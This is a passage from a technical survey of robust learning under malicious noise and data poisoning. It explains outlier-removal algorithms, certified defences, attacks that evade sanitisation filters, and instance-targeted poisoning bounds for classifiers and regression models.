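Klivans and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof, first for clean points spread uniformly over a ball. With the data rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction, and m examples, it works as follows:

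1. Find the direction in which the sample has the greatest variance. This is a standard calculation called principal component analysis.
2. If that variance is below 10 ln m, go to step 4.
3. Delete every point whose squared distance along that direction is at least 10 ln m, and return to step 1.
4. Multiply the remaining points by their labels and use the average as the weight vector.

These limits are much looser than the one in the example. For 1,000 points, 10 ln m is about 69, so only the last of the four attacks in the table would lead to any deletions. The loose cutoff protects the clean points, because very few of them lie that far out in any direction, and it weakens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor.

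The proof bounds both the clean points that the algorithm deletes and the harm from the false points that it keeps. In each round, the algorithm deletes at most 6n ln m clean points. The clean points contribute at most 2 to the variance, so the false ones must account for almost all of the excess. False points inside the cutoff can't do this even if they make up half the sample, which means that at least (4m ln m)/n false points must lie beyond it. With a trillion examples in 10,000 dimensions, each round would remove at least 11 billion false points and at most 1.7 million clean ones. (The proof needs samples of roughly this size, since m has to grow at least as fast as n³.)

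When the deletions stop, the variance is limited in every direction, and so is the harm. The √(ηV) bound makes the final error roughly √(η log m). The algorithm therefore tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order

ε² / log(n/ε).

The tolerable noise rate now depends on the number of dimensions only through a logarithm, but it also depends on the square of the target error. Halving the target error therefore reduces the tolerable noise rate to about a quarter.

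A second algorithm handles data from *isotropic log-concave* distributions. An isotropic distribution has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. A log-concave distribution has a density of the form e^(−ψ(x)) with ψ convex, which gives it a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes are log-concave.

Averaging isn't accurate enough for these distributions even on clean data, because the average may not point along w. But once the outliers are removed, it does slightly better than guessing. Klivans and colleagues therefore use *boosting*, which trains many such weak classifiers, each on a sample that gives more weight to the examples earlier ones got wrong, and combines them. Boosting can also give extra weight to false examples, but the version they use never multiplies an example's probability by more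 than 1/ε, so the noise rate grows by at most that factor. The tolerated rate falls to order ε³/log²(n/ε).

If the adversary can only flip labels, the algorithm skips the removal step, because the points are all genuine and so lie no further out than clean data would.

### Narrower bands and fractional weights

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) removed both the dependence on dimension and the extra powers of ε. The paper appeared at a conference in 2014 and in a journal in 2017. The table compares its result with those of earlier fast methods for halfspaces through the origin. It omits constants and, in the first and third rows, logarithmic factors.

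| Method | Clean points | Malicious noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li's small batches | any distribution | ε/n |
| Plain averaging | uniform on a ball | ε/√n |
| Averaging after deleting pairs of points that are too close together | uniform on a ball | ε/n^(1/4) |
| Klivans and colleagues | uniform on a ball | ε²/log(n/ε) |
| The same, with boosting | isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(n/ε) |
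| Awasthi and colleagues | isotropic log-concave | ε |

The third row describes a different kind of pruning, due to Kalai and others. Random points in many dimensions are far apart, so two that nearly coincide are suspect, and deleting such pairs stops the adversary from concentrating its points in one place. By these formulas, this method does better in many cases than the later 2009 algorithm. For ε = 0.1, the fourth row does better than the third only above about 90 million dimensions, although the missing constants could change that figure a great deal.

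The new algorithm replaces averaging with the *hinge loss*. For a weight vector w and an example x with label y, the loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ).

The hinge loss is zero if x is on the correct side of the boundary by at least τ, and it grows steadily as x moves to the wrong side. Finding the w with the smallest total hinge loss is fast, whereas minimising the number of mistakes is NP-hard. But hinge loss gives distant mistakes more weight. With τ = 0.1, a false example 10 units on the wrong side has a loss of 101, about as much as a hundred clean examples on the boundary. If an adversary puts all its points directly opposite w, a bad classifier can have the smallest hinge loss, so plain hinge loss tolerates noise only up to order ε²/√n.

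The first change was to learn in a band around the current boundary that narrows each round. Each round starts from the current weight vector and keeps only the points within a distance b of its boundary. The target and every classifier still under consideration agree on nearly all points outside the band, so the learner only needs to get the error inside it below some fixed fraction to reduce the overall error by a constant factor. About log(1/ε) rounds bring the error down to ε.

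The adversary can put all its false points inside the band. If 0.1 percent of the sample is false and the band holds 4 percent of the clean points, up to about 2.4 percent of the points in the band are false. If the final band holds 1 percent of the clean points, the false share can reach about 9 percent. In general, it can reach about η/ε by the last round.

The learner can tolerate this because the variance shrinks along with the band. All the classifiers still under consideration have weight vectors that point almost straight across the band, and clean points vary only by about b in those directions. The variance limit can therefore be of order b² instead of 1. With a noise rate of η/b and a variance of b², the √(ηV) bound limits the harm to about b√(η/b). The learner also shrinks τ in proportion to b, so the harm relative to the scale of the hinge loss is √(η/b), which only has to stay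 below a constant. In the 2009 algorithm, √η had to stay below ε. The bands therefore relax the requirement on η from order ε² to order ε.

Bands are enough if the adversary can only flip labels. A malicious adversary, however, can place a point very close to the boundary but enormously far along it. Such a point is inside the band, and a small tilt of the boundary changes its loss by a huge amount. At a distance of 1,000, a tilt of 0.01 radians moves the boundary by 10 units. So the learner also has to deal with outliers in every round, and for this the algorithm uses weights in place of outright deletion. It gives each point x a weight q(x) that satisfies three conditions:

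- Every weight is between 0 and 1.
- The average weight is at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small allowance for lost data.
- In every direction close to the current weight vector, the weighted variance is at most a constant times b².

The learner then minimises the hinge loss on examples drawn in proportion to their weights. Suitable weights must exist, because giving 1 to every clean point and 0 to every false one meets all three conditions. The learner can't find those exact weights, but any others that meet the conditions will do, since the third condition limits the harm from the weight left on false points. In the earlier example with 20 points at distance 10, a learner that allows a variance of 2 could give those points a weight of one half, which would lower the variance from about 3 to about 2 and halve their pull.

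To delete only whole points under these conditions, the learner would have to search through subsets of the sample. If it can delete fractions of points, the task becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The program has infinitely many constraints, one for each direction, but the learner can check them all by finding the direction with the greatest weighted variance and comparing that variance with the limit. Using weights also avoids the high cutoff that the 2009 algorithm needs to protect clean points.

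With both changes, the algorithm tolerates malicious noise up to Cε for some constant C, which Awasthi and colleagues do not calculate. No learner can tolerate more than ε/(1 + ε), so only the constant is left to improve. The weights don't depend on the labels, so the learner can prune the data before requesting any. The number of labels it needs grows only with a power of log(1/ε), which helps when a person has to supply them.

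### Nasty noise and curved tests

All these results concern malicious noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues extended outlier removal to nasty noise and to classes beyond halfspaces. One such class is *polynomial threshold functions*, which are positive where some polynomial is positive. If the gardener's seeds come up inside an ellipse of temperatures and humidities, the rule is a polynomial threshold function of degree 2.

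Averaging the labelled points estimates the average of y·xi for each coordinate xi. For a function of degree k, Diakonikolas and colleagues also estimate the average of y times each product of up to k coordinates, such as y·x1x2. These averages are the *Chow parameters* of the function. On clean data from a normal distribution, the Chow parameters determine the function, and an algorithm can recover it from good estimates of them.

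The removal test has to protect all these averages. The learner looks for a polynomial of degree at most k, rather than a direction, whose average square is larger in the sample than it would be on clean data. It then looks for a cutoff T beyond which the sample contains more than four times as many points as the clean distribution allows, plus a small margin, and deletes every point beyond T. At least two thirds of the deleted points are then false. The learner repeats this until no polynomial has too large an average square. The authors describe the 2009 removal step as a weaker version of this filter.

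Tests that use nonlinear polynomials can also be more sensitive than tests of variance. Suppose 2 percent of the points in a standard normal sample are false and lie 5 units from the mean in one direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to only about 1.5. The average square of the polynomial (x² − 1)/√2, which is also 1 on clean data, rises to about 6.7 because the polynomial is about 17 at each false point.

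The assumption about the clean data also limits the harm a nasty adversary can do by removing clean points, because a distribution with light tails has few extreme points to remove. For example, removing the highest 2 percent of values from a standard normal sample lowers the mean by only about 0.05. Light tails limit the effect of removals on the other averages in the same way.

The learner needs to know the clean distribution's averages of products of up to 2k coordinates and how quickly its tails fall off. It knows both for normal data. The resulting error is of order η for all halfspaces, including those whose boundary misses the origin, and no learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The guarantee is much weaker for polynomial threshold functions of degree k, where the error is roughly η^(1/(k+1)). At degree 2, a noise rate of 1 percent gives an error of about 22 percent,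 ignoring constant factors. The larger error comes more from the Chow parameters than from the pruning, because two quite different functions of degree k can have nearly the same Chow parameters.

A third algorithm learns intersections of a fixed number of halfspaces, such as a triangle in the plane. Its error bound grows with the number of halfspaces but does not depend on the number of dimensions. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, no earlier fast algorithm with a meaningful guarantee was known even for two halfspaces under malicious noise.

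### Data made of yes-or-no answers

If every coordinate is +1 (yes) or −1 (no), the possible points form the *hypercube*, and all of them are the same distance from the origin. No single point is remote, but a collection of points can still be suspicious. With 100 coordinates, the polynomial (x1 + … + x100)²/100 averages 1 over the hypercube but equals 100 at the point where every coordinate is +1. If 2 percent of the sample consists of copies of that point, the sample average rises to about 3.

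Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models*, built a removal test on such polynomials. A constant-depth circuit computes its label using a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with any number of inputs. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan showed in 1993 how to learn these circuits from clean, uniformly distributed points. For three decades, nobody extended their result to an adversary who can change the points as well as the labels.

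The learner assumes that clean points are uniform on the hypercube, so it can generate its own reference sample by tossing coins. It then uses a linear program to find the low-degree polynomial with the largest average on the training data, among those that are never negative on either sample and have a small average on the reference sample. If that largest average is small, the pruning is finished. Otherwise, there must be a cutoff for which the share of training points where the polynomial exceeds it is at least twice the share of reference points, plus a margin. The learner deletes the training points above the cutoff and solves the program again. Because of the factor of two, it never deletes more clean points than false ones.

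The polynomials have to be non-negative because of how the learner uses the pruned data. It follows from a theorem of Mark Braverman's that the output of every small constant-depth circuit lies between two low-degree polynomials whose gap is small on average under the uniform distribution. This gap is itself a non-negative polynomial, so after pruning its average on the remaining points is small too. The circuit is then close to a polynomial on those points, even though they may no longer be uniformly distributed, and the learner can find a good approximation by fitting a polynomial to the labels.

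The final error is at most 2η + ε under nasty noise, which is the best possible for hypotheses with fixed labels. The running time is slightly more than polynomial but essentially the same as for clean data, and cryptographic assumptions imply that no algorithm can be much faster. However, the method assumes uniform data. The columns in most real tables of yes-or-no answers are correlated, and this test would handle the correlation as if it were caused by an attack and delete honest records.

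Narrow bands stop working for halfspaces on the hypercube. For the rule "x1 + x2 is positive", half of all points lie exactly on the boundary, so every band around it contains at least half the data. For the rule "x1 is positive", no point is closer to the boundary than 1, so a narrow band is empty. The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues works here, but the error bound they could prove shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of η.

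*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that achieves an error of η^c + ε for some constant c. The algorithm assumes that the clean points are uniformly distributed. It relies on the fact that every halfspace on the hypercube is close to one that either depends on only a few coordinates or has a few heavy weights and many small ones of comparable size.

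Pruning plays only a small part in this algorithm. To find the coordinates with the heaviest weights, the learner averages y·xi for each i. Every term is +1 or −1, so the false examples can't shift the average by much and the learner doesn't need to delete any. To learn those weights, it uses a sample so small that it probably contains no false examples, much like one of Kearns and Li's batches. Because of an earlier theorem, we can treat a nasty adversary as one that acts before the sample is drawn, so the adversary can't target the small sample.

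Outliers matter only for the many small weights, which the learner finds by minimising the hinge loss. The learner first deletes points until averages of low powers, such as squares and fourth powers, are bounded in every direction. It uses the small weights themselves instead of a narrow band. A sum of many small contributions of similar size is almost normally distributed, so few clean points fall very close to the boundary.

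For label noise, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove an error bound of order η^(1/25). Ignoring constants, this bound is 83 percent at a noise rate of 1 percent, which is worse than guessing, and it falls to 10 percent only at a noise rate of 10^(−25). They note that the exponent can perhaps be improved. The result shows that polynomial time is possible for this problem, but the bound is too weak to offer useful protection.

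### How much a variance test can miss

A separate line of work uses hinge loss and fractional weights without the bands. It assumes that the clean data come in log-concave clusters and that every clean point is at least a distance γ, the *margin*, from the boundary. For nearly every clean point, a fixed share of the other clean points must also lie at about the same distance from the boundary. This last condition leaves no rare region where a few false examples could outnumber the clean ones, so the learner can reach any error ε at a constant noise rate, despite the limit of ε/(1 + ε) on the noise rate for arbitrary distributions.

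In a 2025 paper by Shen, the tolerated noise rate is 2^(−32), or about one example in four billion. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, shows that the variance test is part of the reason that constant is so small.

In Li's worst case, the adversary hides false points among genuine ones. Suppose the noise rate η is 1 percent, and the clean data include two small clusters 10 units from the origin on opposite sides, with 200 points for every 10,000 in the sample. The adversary adds 100 false points in the same two places, labelled so that they all pull the classifier the same way. They add 0.01 × 10², or 1, to the variance, which stays within the limit the test must allow for such data. The test doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish the false points from the genuine ones beside them. On average, at least a third of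 the false weight remains after any reweighting the test permits. The full pull of the false points is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, or √η, so a constant fraction of √η remains.

In the earlier example, √(ηV) was an upper limit on the harm an adversary could do despite a variance test. Li's construction shows that the adversary can do harm of that order for this family of distributions, so a better analysis of the same test could not lower the limit by more than a constant factor.

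A test based on higher powers can do better. The false points add 0.01 × 10⁴, or 100, to the average fourth power in that direction, far more than a fourth-power test would allow. This test can't separate the false points from the genuine points in the clusters either, so it has to reduce the weight of both. In general, limiting averages up to the power 2t reduces the harm from order η^(1/2) to order η^(1 − 1/(2t)), with a running time of n^(O(t)). For 1 percent noise, this is 10 percent with variances, 3.2 percent with fourth powers and 2.2 percent with sixth powers. But the bound also contains a factor proportional to t, which changes the figures to 10, 6.3 and 6.5 percent, so going beyond fourth powers doesn't help at this noise rate.

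Li also gives an exact formula for the most probability a distribution can put at a given distance while its low-degree moments match those of the clean distribution. The formula is the *Christoffel function* of the clean distribution, which data analysts already use to detect outliers. For standard normal data in one dimension, a distribution with the correct mean and variance can put at most 1/(1 + c²) of its probability at distance c. At distance 10, that is one point in 101. If the third and fourth moments must also match, the share falls to about one in 5,000.

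The same approach explains a second weakness of Shen's method, which needs a margin that grows with log(1/ε). This requirement is odd because the margin is a property of the data, yet it has to be larger when the target error is smaller. Li proves that a method of this type needs either a margin that grows at least in proportion to √log(1/ε) or powers of order log(1/ε), which make the running time more than polynomial.

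These barriers apply only to methods that get all their information about the clean distribution from such averages. They don't rule out a fast learner that uses the data differently, for example by comparing the labels of points in the same cluster before deciding which ones to trust.

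## From 2017: filtering real datasets, and attacks built to pass the filter

The theorems about outlier removal assume that clean data come from a known kind of distribution. Nobody can guarantee this for emails or film reviews, so people who train classifiers on such data often use a simpler filter, which deletes the most unusual-looking examples. They then train on the rest and test the filter against known attacks. A filter that stops all of these may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) instead calculated an approximate upper bound, for a given dataset and filter, on the damage from any poisoned examples that pass the filter.

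Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker can add false examples but can't change or remove clean ones, like someone who posts fake reviews on a website. They also assume the attacker knows the clean data and the defence. They measure poison as a percentage of the clean data, so 3 percent poison means 30 false examples added to the gardener's 1,000 clean ones.

The defender applies two tests, both based on the *centre* of each class, which is the average of its examples. The *sphere* test deletes an example if it lies too far from the centre of its labelled class. The *slab* test deletes an example if it lies too far from that centre, measured only along the line through the two class centres. An ordinary email falsely labelled as spam might pass the sphere test, but the slab test can delete it if the two classes are far apart. The learner then fits a linear classifier to the remaining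 examples by minimising the hinge loss.

### A ceiling on the damage

Suppose for now that the defender somehow knows the true centres, so the poison can't influence the filter. The learner chooses the classifier with the smallest total hinge loss on the examples it keeps, clean and false together. Any other classifier w has at least as much total loss on the same examples. Since hinge loss is never negative, the loss of the learner's choice on the clean examples alone can't exceed that total either. Its average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

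L(w) + ε · M(w),

where L(w) is the average loss of w on the clean data, M(w) is the largest loss of w at any point the filter accepts, and ε is the amount of poison.

The formula doesn't depend on where the attacker puts the poison, so it covers every attack. Suppose some w has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point the filter accepts. With 30 percent poison, the ceiling is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the learner misclassifies at most 9 percent of the clean data.

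Any w gives a valid ceiling on the damage, and finding the w that gives the lowest ceiling is a convex problem, which computers can usually solve quickly. The same search produces an actual attack. If the damage from that attack comes close to the ceiling, the ceiling can't be far above the worst possible damage.

The result is approximate because it uses the loss on the training data in place of the loss on new data, which requires a large enough sample. It also assumes that the learner keeps all its clean examples, which is reasonable only if the ones the filter deletes matter little. Steinhardt and colleagues describe cutoffs at the 70th percentile of the clean data, where each test alone rejects about 30 percent of clean examples. The theorems about trimming and outlier removal limit this loss of clean examples, whereas the certificate assumes that it is harmless.

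In return, the certificate needs no assumption about the shape of the clean distribution, because it uses the clean data directly. A defender under attack doesn't have the clean data on its own, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the calculation to assess a filter at the design stage, on known datasets, and not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

### Resistant images and vulnerable reviews

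They tried it on four datasets with two classes each: MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s), Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), Enron (spam and ordinary email), and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews).

The image datasets resisted poisoning well when the filter used the true centres. Even with 30 percent poison, the upper bound on the error was 7 percent for MNIST-1-7 and 10 percent for Dogfish, and no attack tested pushed the error above 4 percent. On IMDB, just 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent.

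An IMDB review is represented by the words it contains, out of a vocabulary of 89,527, and most of these words are unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. Genuine reviews differ in so many irrelevant words that the sphere has to be wide to include them. An attacker can then place a false review that whole distance away in the few directions that do the most harm. Deleting the points furthest from the origin fails in 400 dimensions for the same reason. The slab test adds little protection because the centres of the two classes are close together.

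### When the poison moves the centres

A real defender has to compute the centres from the data it is trying to filter. Suppose one class has C clean examples and the attacker adds P false ones at a single point. The false examples pull the computed centre towards them, so they can lie outside the original sphere and still pass. If the radius r stays fixed and there is no slab test, they can lie up to r(1 + P/C) from the true centre, and at that distance they move the computed centre by r · P/C. With two classes of equal size and all the poison in one of them, 3 percent poison can move that class's centre by 6 percent of the radius, and 30 percent can move it by 60 percent.

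A large shift also turns the line between the centres, so the slab test measures distance in the wrong direction. With computed centres and 30 percent poison, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1 to 40 percent and on Dogfish from 1 to 22 percent. The earlier ceilings no longer apply because the attacker now influences which points the filter accepts. The researchers could still certify both datasets with up to 5 percent poison.

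The outlier-removal algorithm of Klivans, Long and Servedio also measures variance on corrupted data, but it compares that variance with a limit the attacker can't raise, because the limit comes from the assumed distribution. A filter that computes its own centres from the data has no such independent limit.

### Poison that passes every test

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version 2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five common filters against an attacker who prepares for them. Two were the sphere and slab tests with computed centres. The others deleted examples that were far from their nearest neighbours, had a high loss under a classifier trained on all the data, or didn't fit the main directions of variation in the data. Each filter deleted the most suspicious 5 percent of each class, and the attacker added at most 3 percent poison.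 The last column of the table shows the error with whichever filter limited the damage most.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

The filters deleted enough examples to have removed all the poison. On Enron, the attacker added about 124 emails and each filter deleted about 213. But the filters test each example separately, so the attacker can choose poisoned examples that each pass every test but together have a large effect. Older attacks that did not account for the filters failed.

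The sphere test was essential, since an attacker with no limit on distance can change the classifier arbitrarily. The tests based on neighbours and on the main directions of variation added almost no protection. Penalising large weights more heavily did not help either, although it reduces the influence of any single example. On Enron, a heavier penalty generally increased the error under the sphere test, probably because the classifier could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data.

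These attackers knew a great deal, including the test set and the exact training method. When the defender trained the classifier slightly differently, the filter based on loss prevented much of the damage, but the other four still failed.

On Enron, the error rose by about seven times the amount of poison. With minimum disagreement, the 124 added emails could have caused at most 124 extra mistakes on the 4,137 clean ones, or 3 percentage points, by the same counting as under malicious noise. Koh and colleagues make the same point, but they used the hinge loss because it is fast to minimise. Awasthi, Balcan and Long also used the hinge loss, but they could limit the harm because they assumed the clean data came from a log-concave distribution.

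Koh and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of clean data would fix the filters, because even with a perfect model of normally distributed data, an adversary could still shift the averages with plausible points. They regard proofs under stated assumptions as the best standard for a defence.

Building a filter for one known attack is much easier. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) designed four filters for an attack whose false examples cluster tightly near the centre of the wrong class. Two of the filters separated false from clean examples without error on two image datasets, though such a result depends on the attacker not changing the attack in response. One of these two deletes examples that are unusually close to their neighbours, whereas the neighbour test that Koh and colleagues broke deletes those that are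 unusually far away.

### Filters that do worse than nothing

Koh and colleagues had suggested Sever, published by Diakonikolas and others in 2018, as a target for future attacks. Sever applies a variance-based test to each example's pull on the model, and early results were promising. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) took up the suggestion for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Its four datasets cover loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, with between 253 and 9,868 training examples each. The attacker controls up to 45 percent of the data and balances damage against the risk of detection, without knowing which defence it faces.

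When the attacker prioritised stealth, most defences left the model less accurate than it would have been if trained on all the data. Some also failed against attackers who did not try to be stealthy, and helped only when less than about 15 percent of the data was false.

One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the examples that the model fits best. This works while false examples have larger errors than clean ones. But enough false examples can pull the model so far towards them that the clean examples have the larger errors, and TRIM then deletes those instead. In an artificial test with a single input, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of false examples, but it still began to fail when about 24 percent of the examples were false.

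A real defender doesn't know how many training examples are false. To prepare for heavy poisoning, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the filters that need this number to reject 40 percent of the data. If only 10 percent is false, even a filter that catches every false example also deletes three clean ones for each false one. With the 253 house prices, it would delete about 76 of the 228 clean examples.

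The trimming rule for rectangles also deletes too many clean points if its limit K is set too high, but the proof bounds the resulting error because the target must be a rectangle. The regression filters have no such bound. They delete the examples that the current model fits worst, and if the model is already wrong, those may be the ones that would have corrected it.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a filter that can be used without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. It fits a model that estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, and deletes examples that fall outside a band around them. The band widens when poison makes the data less consistent. BayesClean did better than most of the other filters once the poison exceeded 20 to 30 percent. However, the attacks were not designed to evade BayesClean in particular, so it could do worse against attacks that were.

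### What a few trusted examples restore

If the defender can check some examples by hand, the simplest use for them is to compute the class centres from them. If R is the typical distance of a genuine example from the centre of its class, then the average of m randomly chosen genuine examples lies about R/√m from the true centre, in any number of dimensions. With 100 checked examples per class, the computed centre is off by about a tenth of R. This is no improvement on the 6 percent shift that 3 percent poison can cause, but far better than the 60 percent shift at 30 percent poison. The slab test needs more checked examples if the two centres are close together, because a small error in either centre then greatly changes the direction of the line between them.

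Trusted centres could therefore restore most of the protection lost on the image datasets. They wouldn't help on IMDB, where the filter's test doesn't suit the data and the attack succeeded even when the filter used the true centres.

Checked examples can also reveal an attack. A classifier with 3 percent error makes one or two mistakes on 50 genuine emails, while one with 24 percent error makes about 12. Fifty checked emails would probably reveal the Enron attack, but not which training examples to delete.

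A method called DUTI does look for those examples, by measuring how strongly each one affects the model's error on a trusted set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave it trusted sets about 3 percent as large as the training data. It generally performed well but did poorly on house prices, where the trusted set had only eight examples.

### Cleaning a dataset with 22 verified images

Koh and colleagues left open whether a small trusted set is enough to defeat an attacker without discarding too much unusual but genuine data. Han, Atefi and colleagues tried this in *SAGE* (October 2026) with only 22 images: 20 clean ones, two from each of ten classes, and two that an expert has confirmed to be false. The false images have correct labels but contain small, hard-to-see changes meant to make the trained network misclassify one chosen image. Earlier methods typically assumed between 100 and 1,000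 verified clean examples, and one assumed 10,000.

SAGE converts each image into 256 numbers using a neural network trained on a separate collection of photographs. Images of the same kind of object should get similar numbers. SAGE then scores each image in the suspect dataset by taking a weighted average over the 22 verified images, counting false ones as 1 and clean ones as 0, and giving far more weight to those most similar to the image being scored. It deletes the image if the score is at least one half. Because 20 of the verified images are clean and only two are false, this happens only if the false ones have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones. SAGE fits no parameters to the 22 images, so it avoids the overfitting that would affect an ordinary classifier trained on so few.

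The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images, with 500 false images among them. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several filters that use no verified examples. Deep k-NN deletes images whose label differs from that of most similar images. Meta-Sift ranks the images and, in these experiments, deletes the 1,000 ranked lowest. EPIC deletes images that become isolated from the rest during training. The table shows averages over 20 trials of one attack.

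| Filter | Images deleted | False images among them | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC discarded 40 percent of the dataset and still left about 440 of the 500 false images in place. Across three attacks at three strengths each, SAGE deleted between 1.5 and 2.0 percent of the images. It found at least 480 of the false ones on average and lost between about 270 and 510 clean images. The two methods look equally good if we compare only the attacks that succeeded.

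The first row of the table is harder to compare with the others. Deep k-NN deleted less than half a percent of the images, which can hardly account for a drop of almost five points in accuracy. Some other difference in training may have caused the drop, and could also explain part of the fall in successful attacks.

SAGE was less thorough on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, finding only 126 of 250 false images. Filtering still reduced the attack's successes from six in 20 trials to two. Four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded in 13 to 46 percent of attempts against SAGE.

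SAGE's 20 clean images roughly stand in for the known distribution in the outlier-removal theorems, and they have to cover every class. In a separate comparison, SAGE deleted about 200 clean images when the clean references were balanced across classes, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked the references without regard to class.

The two false images are a sample of the attack itself, which the theorems don't assume is available. The sample helps only if the remaining false images resemble it. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the false images more varied, though somewhat less effective, but they did not test SAGE against such an attacker.

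They also did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean references is false. In earlier work that they cite, one false image among 100 references made a detector perform worse than chance, and professional inspectors missed more than 86 percent of false images of this kind. Verifying even 22 images may therefore take careful forensic work.

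## From 2020: attacks aimed at a single prediction

A PAC learner's error bound, ε, limits its average error over new examples. If ε is 1 percent, the learner can be right about 99 examples in every 100 and still always get one particular example wrong. Some adversaries care only about one prediction. A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data, for instance, wants a single application approved and has no reason to spoil the bank's other decisions. Filters for untargeted poison are designed to limit average error, which such an attack barely changes.

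In *instance-targeted poisoning*, the adversary knows the test input before it alters the training data, but the learner doesn't know which input is the target. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines several versions. The main one is a targeted form of nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the clean sample and the test example (x, y), and may then replace up to b of the m training examples. It can therefore choose a different corrupted sample for each test input. The test example counts as an error if any permitted replacement makes the learner mislabel x.

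### Why a chosen target costs more

Suppose the gardener has 1,000 records, the adversary may change 20, and the learner uses minimum disagreement. The adversary picks a strip along the right-hand edge of the true rectangle that holds 39 positive records, and relabels the innermost 20 as negative. The true rectangle now disagrees with 20 records, while a narrower one that leaves out the strip disagrees with only 19. The learner therefore chooses the narrower one and gets about 3.9 percent of readings wrong, just under the untargeted limit of 2η.

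The adversary could have done the same at any of the other three edges, but it can make only one attack. If it knows the test reading in advance, it can attack the edge whose strip contains that reading. Every reading in the four strips, about 15 percent of the total, is therefore vulnerable, even though no single corrupted sample causes wrong predictions on more than about 4 percent of readings.

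### How large a budget learning survives

Gao and colleagues proved that any class that is PAC learnable from clean data stays learnable if the budget b grows more slowly than the sample size m, as √m does. The error then approaches zero as m grows.

Suppose the adversary may replace 100 examples out of a million. If it can't see the learner's random choices, the learner can keep 100 examples chosen at random and discard the rest. The chance of keeping a replaced example is then at most 1 percent. In general, if the adversary may replace b of m examples, the learner keeps √(m/b) of them and the chance is at most √(b/m). This discards almost all of the data, but the learner doesn't need to suspect any particular example.

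An adversary that can see the random choices would put its false examples among those the learner is going to use. For this case, Gao and colleagues adapted a method from Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The learner splits the million examples into 10,000 parts of 100, trains a model on each part, and returns the majority label. The 100 false examples can affect at most 100 of the models, so they can change the result only where the vote was close.

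Some classes fail badly when the budget is a fixed share of the sample, however small. Gao and colleagues show this for halfspaces in three dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin. The clean points lie on two horizontal circles, a positive one above the origin and a negative one the same distance below. The adversary attacks a point on the upper circle by flipping the labels on a short arc around it and on the arc of the lower circle directly opposite through the origin. A slightly tilted plane then fits every label. With a budget of 1 percent, each arc can hold a third of a percent of the data.

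The corrupted sample therefore looks exactly like clean data for which the tilted plane is the target concept. A learner whose error on clean data goes to zero has to learn that plane, which misclassifies the chosen point. The same attack works at every point on both circles, so the error under targeted attack approaches 100 percent. An untargeted attack with the same budget would give minimum disagreement an error of at most about 2 percent.

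In high dimensions, these attacks need to change a smaller share of the training data. For points spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that the critical budget is of order m/√n, where m is the number of training examples. In 100 dimensions, an adversary who replaces 0.1 percent of a large sample can threaten at most about 5 percent of inputs. In a million dimensions, flipping 2 percent of the labels can threaten 99 percent of inputs, if the learner returns a halfspace and is accurate on clean data. Most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie within about 1/√n of the boundary, so a small tilt moves the boundary past them.

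Gao and colleagues also attacked four kinds of model trained on real data. The more accurate kinds, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and two standard remedies for overfitting did not help.

### The best possible error grows with d

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) worked out the best achievable error for a fixed noise rate η. When some concept fits the clean data perfectly, this error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension.

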